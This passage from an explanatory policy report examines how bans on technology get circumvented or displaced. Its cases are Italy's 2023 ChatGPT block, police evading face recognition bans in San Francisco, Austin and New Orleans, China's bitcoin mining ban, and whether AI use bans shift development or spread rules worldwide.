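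- switch to a less examined product, such as a general-purpose chatbot that nobody tested for choosing tenants.

If the landlord moves to another city, the local applicants are safe from the AI and people elsewhere face it instead. In the other three cases, the same applicants face the same risk or a worse one, and that risk is harder for the city to detect.

### Italy's block of ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced a block on ChatGPT that took effect the next day. The Garante saw no legal basis for OpenAI's mass collection of personal data to train its models. *The lessons learned from Italy's ban of ChatGPT* (Pollicino and De Gregorio, 2023) lists child protection among the main questions the case raised.

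The block stopped Italians from using ChatGPT for anything, rather than banning particular uses. But it is unusually easy to study because it came suddenly and affected only Italy, while neighbouring countries kept access.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used public GitHub records to compare the output of about 1,800 programmers in Italy with that of about 6,400 in Austria and France. If output fell in Italy but not in the other countries, the block was the likely cause. The paper reported that Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after the block and then recovered.

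This figure refers only to the chance that a programmer released a finished version of some software on a given day, which fell by 1.2 percentage points from about 2.4%. The drop appeared only among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation in their profiles. Even for them, broader measures of work showed no significant change.

A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced their paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*. They used data on more than 36,000 programmers, added Spain to the comparison and found no significant overall fall in output. People with newer GitHub accounts, whom they treated as less experienced, were about 10% more likely to get some work done in the first two business days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their changes. More experienced programmers resolved slightly fewer reported problems.

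One possible reason is that the ChatGPT of early 2023 made many programming mistakes that beginners couldn't spot. Programmers now rely on far better models, so a similar block would probably reduce their productivity more. *Beyond Code* (2025), a separate study of the Italian block, estimates an immediate 8.7% fall in productivity. The later estimates range from no overall loss to a loss of about 9%, and they cover only the short term.

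The evidence that Italians looked for ways round the block is more consistent. Kreitmeir and Raschky used searches in other EU countries to estimate how much Italians would have searched Google for VPNs without the block. On a 100-point scale, actual search interest was 52 points above that estimate on the first working day and averaged 21 points above it over the working week. The number of Italians using bridges, which are unlisted entry points to the anonymity network Tor, rose by about 9%.

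Searches for VPNs faded within days, as we would expect if people stopped looking once they found one that worked. But nobody could observe how many of these people reached ChatGPT. Many companies forbid VPNs on work computers, so employees probably had more trouble than people at home. Some programmers may have switched to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also used OpenAI's technology and stayed available.

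The Garante lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI explained more clearly how it used data, gave Europeans a form to object to training on their data and started asking Italians their age. Although people could get around the four-week block, OpenAI made these changes because it wanted to do business openly in Italy. In December 2024 the Garante also fined the company €15 million, and OpenAI challenged the fine in court.

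The Garante had less influence over DeepSeek. In January 2025 it ordered the Chinese company to stop processing Italians' data, after DeepSeek told it that European law didn't apply to the company. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download DeepSeek's open-weight models.

### Police who asked their neighbours

In 2019 San Francisco became the first major American city to ban its police and other departments from using face recognition. By May 2024, 21 cities or counties and the state of Vermont had voted to ban police use, according to a trade association cited by MacMillan (2024) in the Washington Post. Legislators worried about errors, which are more common for people of colour. Police have wrongfully arrested at least eight Americans after false matches.

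A police department that can't use facial recognition software usually has neighbours that can. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021) examined 17 bans. Officials said six of them still let police use results from elsewhere. Pittsburgh's ordinance, which council member Ricky Burgess voted for but called "window dressing", expressly exempts software run by other government bodies.

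Police also got round bans that had no such exemption. MacMillan reports that San Francisco officers asked outside agencies for at least five searches in 2020 and 2021 to identify suspects in robberies, stabbings and an assault. None produced a match. The department said it hadn't authorised the requests and that they broke the city's rules, but it faced no consequences from the city.

Austin's council had tried to prevent this by also forbidding the use of "information obtained" from face recognition. But between May 2022 and January 2024, Austin police received the results of at least 13 searches from Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away, and had explicitly asked for at least six of them. One Leander officer ran most of the searches, and Austin detectives shared his name with each other.

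The intelligence centre that serves police in the San Francisco area runs a face recognition search whenever it gets an identification request, its director told The Markup. A detective can therefore get a match by circulating a suspect's photo, without mentioning face recognition. Chesa Boudin, a former district attorney, believes San Francisco police often did this. The department called his claim an "outlandish conspiracy theory".

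The officers left no trace of face recognition on their own departments' systems, because the departments never had the software. The five San Francisco requests became known because city law requires the police to report each year on their surveillance technology, and a watchdog group gave the report to the Post. Reporters learned of the Austin searches from emails they obtained through public records requests and confidential sources.

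Public records requests don't always work. San Francisco's records appeals body ruled unanimously that the police had failed to respond adequately when the digital rights group EFF asked for documents about face recognition. Defendants can seldom expose a breach either. Police reports rarely mention the technology, and prosecutors in most places don't have to disclose it, because they treat a match as a lead, not evidence.

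### The private cameras of New Orleans

New Orleans banned face recognition in 2020 but relaxed the ban in 2022 to let police request a search for a particular suspect in a violent crime. Police had to report each search to the city council and send a still image to a state centre, where at least two trained examiners had to agree on any match. Investigators complained that this took too long. By May 2025 the process had led to one arrest, according to The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025).

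Meanwhile officers had begun getting face recognition matches faster from Project NOLA, a non-profit group run by a former police officer. The group had installed more than 200 cameras that compared passers-by with a list of wanted people and sent alerts to officers' phones. It claims that the cameras have helped with at least 34 arrests since early 2023, but nobody can check that number. In most of the arrests for which The Washington Post obtained detailed records, officers didn't disclose the face recognition match. The police department left all of these cases out of its reports to the council.

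This case combined two forms of displacement. Project NOLA, a private group, did the searching that the police weren't allowed to do, and its system had none of the checks built into the official one. This is probably the best evidence of a move to a less examined product, but it is indirect, since nobody has shown that officers used Project NOLA because the official route was slow.

The police superintendent paused the alerts in April 2025, two months after the newspaper started asking for records. Project NOLA's staff then passed on suspects' locations by phone, text and email. The local district attorney compared this to a resident reporting a crime she sees from her window, although Project NOLA checks every passer-by against a list of about 250 faces. Police had also asked the group for help. For example, a detective investigating a stolen phone sent it pictures of the thief.

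The council considered authorising the arrangement in the summer of 2025 (Agaro, *Project Dystopia*, 2025). The proposal would have added rules and reporting requirements, but it didn't advance (Michigan Public, *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?*, 2025). In December 2025 Project NOLA was still sending the police what it called "unsolicited" tips.

The superintendent would prefer a city-run system, which the council could at least supervise. That idea stalled, leaving the city without an effective ban or effective rules. It stalled partly because people feared that state or federal agencies would take over the system, for example to find immigrants.

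Other places have loosened their bans too. In 2022 Virginia replaced a near-total ban on local police use of face recognition with conditional permission, and Biometric Update's *Tally of facial recognition bans being overturned keeps growing* was already reporting reversals that spring. In March 2024 San Francisco's voters approved a measure that allows police drones with face recognition, according to SFist's *Report SFPD Skirting SF's Facial Recognition Ban by Just Farming Requests Out* (2024).

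### How much the police bans prevented

The known breaches in San Francisco and Austin total 18 searches over several years. Police in Long Beach, a smaller Californian city, reportedly ran more than 4,000 searches between 2009 and 2020, or over 300 a year. Even if San Francisco's officers hid 50 requests for every one the department reported, they would have made only about 60 a year. Long Beach may have been unusually keen on the technology, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests the bans prevented many searches.

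San Francisco's ban also seems to have influenced official policy. After a dispute over a match in a 2020 gun case, the police department told The Markup that it would no longer be able to use identifications from face recognition. ACLU of Northern California's *The Fight Against Surveillance in San Francisco* credits the ban with stopping police from scanning the faces of protesters they had watched on camera. The group campaigned for the ban, so it isn't neutral, but the claim is plausible because scanning thousands of marchers takes equipment, staff and a budget, which are harder to hide than one photo emailed to a friend at a suburban department.

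New Orleans is the exception because a private group, Project NOLA, already had the cameras. For a ban to work, a city therefore has to cover face recognition results that police get from outsiders as well as police use of the software, and make officers record where each identification came from. Portland, Oregon, went further in 2020 and banned private businesses from using face recognition in places open to the public, which would have ruled out many of Project NOLA's cameras.

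### China's bitcoin miners

Bitcoin miners run computers that make enormous numbers of guesses, competing to add the next batch of transactions to bitcoin's public ledger and receive new bitcoins. The work takes a lot of electricity but can be done anywhere, and a bitcoin mined in Texas is worth as much as one mined in Sichuan. *US becomes largest bitcoin mining center as China ban bites* reports that China's cabinet announced a crackdown in late May 2021, aimed at financial risks.

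The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research group at the University of Cambridge, estimates where mining happens. It uses location data from mining pools, in which miners combine their computing power. The table shows each country's estimated share of the world total.

| | China | United States | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| April 2021, before the ban | 46% | 16.8% | 8.2% |
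| August 2021 | 0% | 35.4% | 18.1% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 37.8% | 13.2% |

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *New data reveals timeline of China's Bitcoin mining exodus* shows that China had already lost much of its share of bitcoin mining before the ban. The ban therefore can't explain the whole decline.

The shares for August 2021 exaggerate how much mining moved abroad. If China's 46% had shut down and no machines had been added anywhere else, the American share would still have risen from 16.8% to about 31%. Computing power itself is a better measure. Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, reports that the world total fell by 38% in June and partly recovered over the next two months, which he takes as a sign that some Chinese equipment was running again overseas. American computing power rose from 26 exahashes (billion billion guesses) per second in June to 71 in January.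 Some of the added machines had come from China, though others were probably new.

Many miners had stayed in China and hidden. China's reported share of the world's bitcoin mining was zero in July and August but 22.3% in September. Nobody could have built that many secret mining sites in a month, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). The Centre thinks a good number of miners never stopped, but at first routed their connections through other countries. Ireland and Germany each had a reported share of more than 4% in August, with little or no sign of actual mining. Later the miners apparently felt safe enough to use Chinese relays, so they reappeared in China's figures.

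Data that depend on what people reveal are least reliable just after a ban, when people have the most reason to hide their activity. A regulator who checked such data in August 2021 would have concluded that China's ban had worked perfectly. China's share of bitcoin mining was slightly lower in January 2022 than in September 2021, but its computing power had grown from 30 to about 40 exahashes per second because the whole network was expanding.

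Five years later, the ban has made China much less important in bitcoin mining but hasn't ended mining there. Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, ranks China third, with 12.2% of global computing power for mining. He works for Luxor, a company that serves the mining industry, and its estimates aren't directly comparable with Cambridge's. He reports that China's computing power fell by 8% over the past year as enforcement in Xinjiang reduced hidden mining.

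Whether China's ban succeeded depends on its purpose. If the government wanted less mining and less financial risk at home, moving the activity abroad was nearly as good as stopping it. The effect on the climate depends only on how much mining happens worldwide and how its electricity is generated, and research cited by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance suggests that the ban made bitcoin's environmental footprint worse.

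### Whether bans have moved AI development

Training AI and mining bitcoin both need buildings full of computers and cheap electricity, and companies can sell the results of either anywhere. Philpot reports that listed mining companies have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and other advanced computing, and some mining sites are switching to this work.

But China banned mining itself, whereas a use ban restricts what people do with a finished product. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a banned system in the EU, wherever it built the system. A start-up that moved from Paris to Boston still couldn't sell emotion recognition for use on French employees. It could also have stayed in Paris to do its research, because the Act largely exempts development and testing before a product goes on the market.

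No well-documented case appears to exist of an AI company moving its research because of a use ban. Companies have withheld products from the EU, but the best-known examples concern regulation in general:

- Apple announced in June 2024 that it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features, citing the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes large platforms work with rivals' products. The features reached European iPhones in spring 2025. That September Apple launched live translation through its earphones outside the EU first, and Europeans had to wait until December.
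- Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, doesn't allow people or companies based in the EU to use the models directly, although they can use products that others build with them. Meta had complained about unpredictable European regulation after a dispute over training AI on Europeans' posts.

Apple's delays lasted only months, and the company was campaigning against the Digital Markets Act at the time, so it had a reason to draw attention to the law's drawbacks. Meta's restriction may have had a more lasting effect, because a developer in Berlin could download a Chinese open-weight model instead. That would be displacement to another supplier, but the developer's activity was not banned.

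Clearview AI's case is closer to a ban. The company built its face recognition database by collecting billions of photos from the internet, a practice that Article 5 now forbids. Several European authorities had already fined it under privacy law. Clearview didn't change its method or move its engineers. It says it has no customers in the EU, and it has continued to sell to American police, including the department in Leander that helped Austin's detectives.

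### When companies apply the strictest rule everywhere

Instead of withdrawing from the market with the strictest rules, companies sometimes follow those rules worldwide. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect when the rules come from the EU. She expects it when the market is too large to abandon, the regulator is strict and able to enforce its rules, the people the rules protect can't easily move elsewhere, and offering different versions in different places is impractical or expensive.

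Apple's charging socket meets these conditions. The EU required a standard socket on phones sold there, and in 2023 Apple put it on new iPhones worldwide because making two kinds of iPhone would have been inconvenient.

Software is easier to vary by region. When the GDPR took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the law's main rights to its customers everywhere. Facebook instead moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish terms of service to its American ones, so the law wouldn't cover them. The companies probably acted differently because Facebook earned nearly all its money from advertising based on personal data, so giving everyone the same rights would have cost it more.

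Rules about how developers train and test AI models are the most likely to spread to other countries. Training a leading model is so expensive that few companies would train two versions. If a developer removes dangerous biology from the training data to satisfy one government, the model lacks that knowledge for users in every country.

A ban on a use of AI is much easier to confine to one place, because a supplier can switch off a feature for users there, as the British nudifier company did for Australians.

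Still, OpenAI's rules against live biometric identification and scraped face databases closely resemble the EU's bans, and they apply in Texas as well as in France. OpenAI may have adopted them for other reasons, since face recognition was controversial long before the AI Act. The rules also have little effect on its business, which doesn't depend on face recognition. Clearview would have had to give up its main product to follow the same rule, so it left Europe instead.

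The EU's ban on nudifiers could have both effects. The maker of a general image tool has to build a filter for Europeans and would gain little by switching it off for everyone else. A nudifier website would lose its whole business by filtering everyone's images, so it is more likely to block only European visitors.
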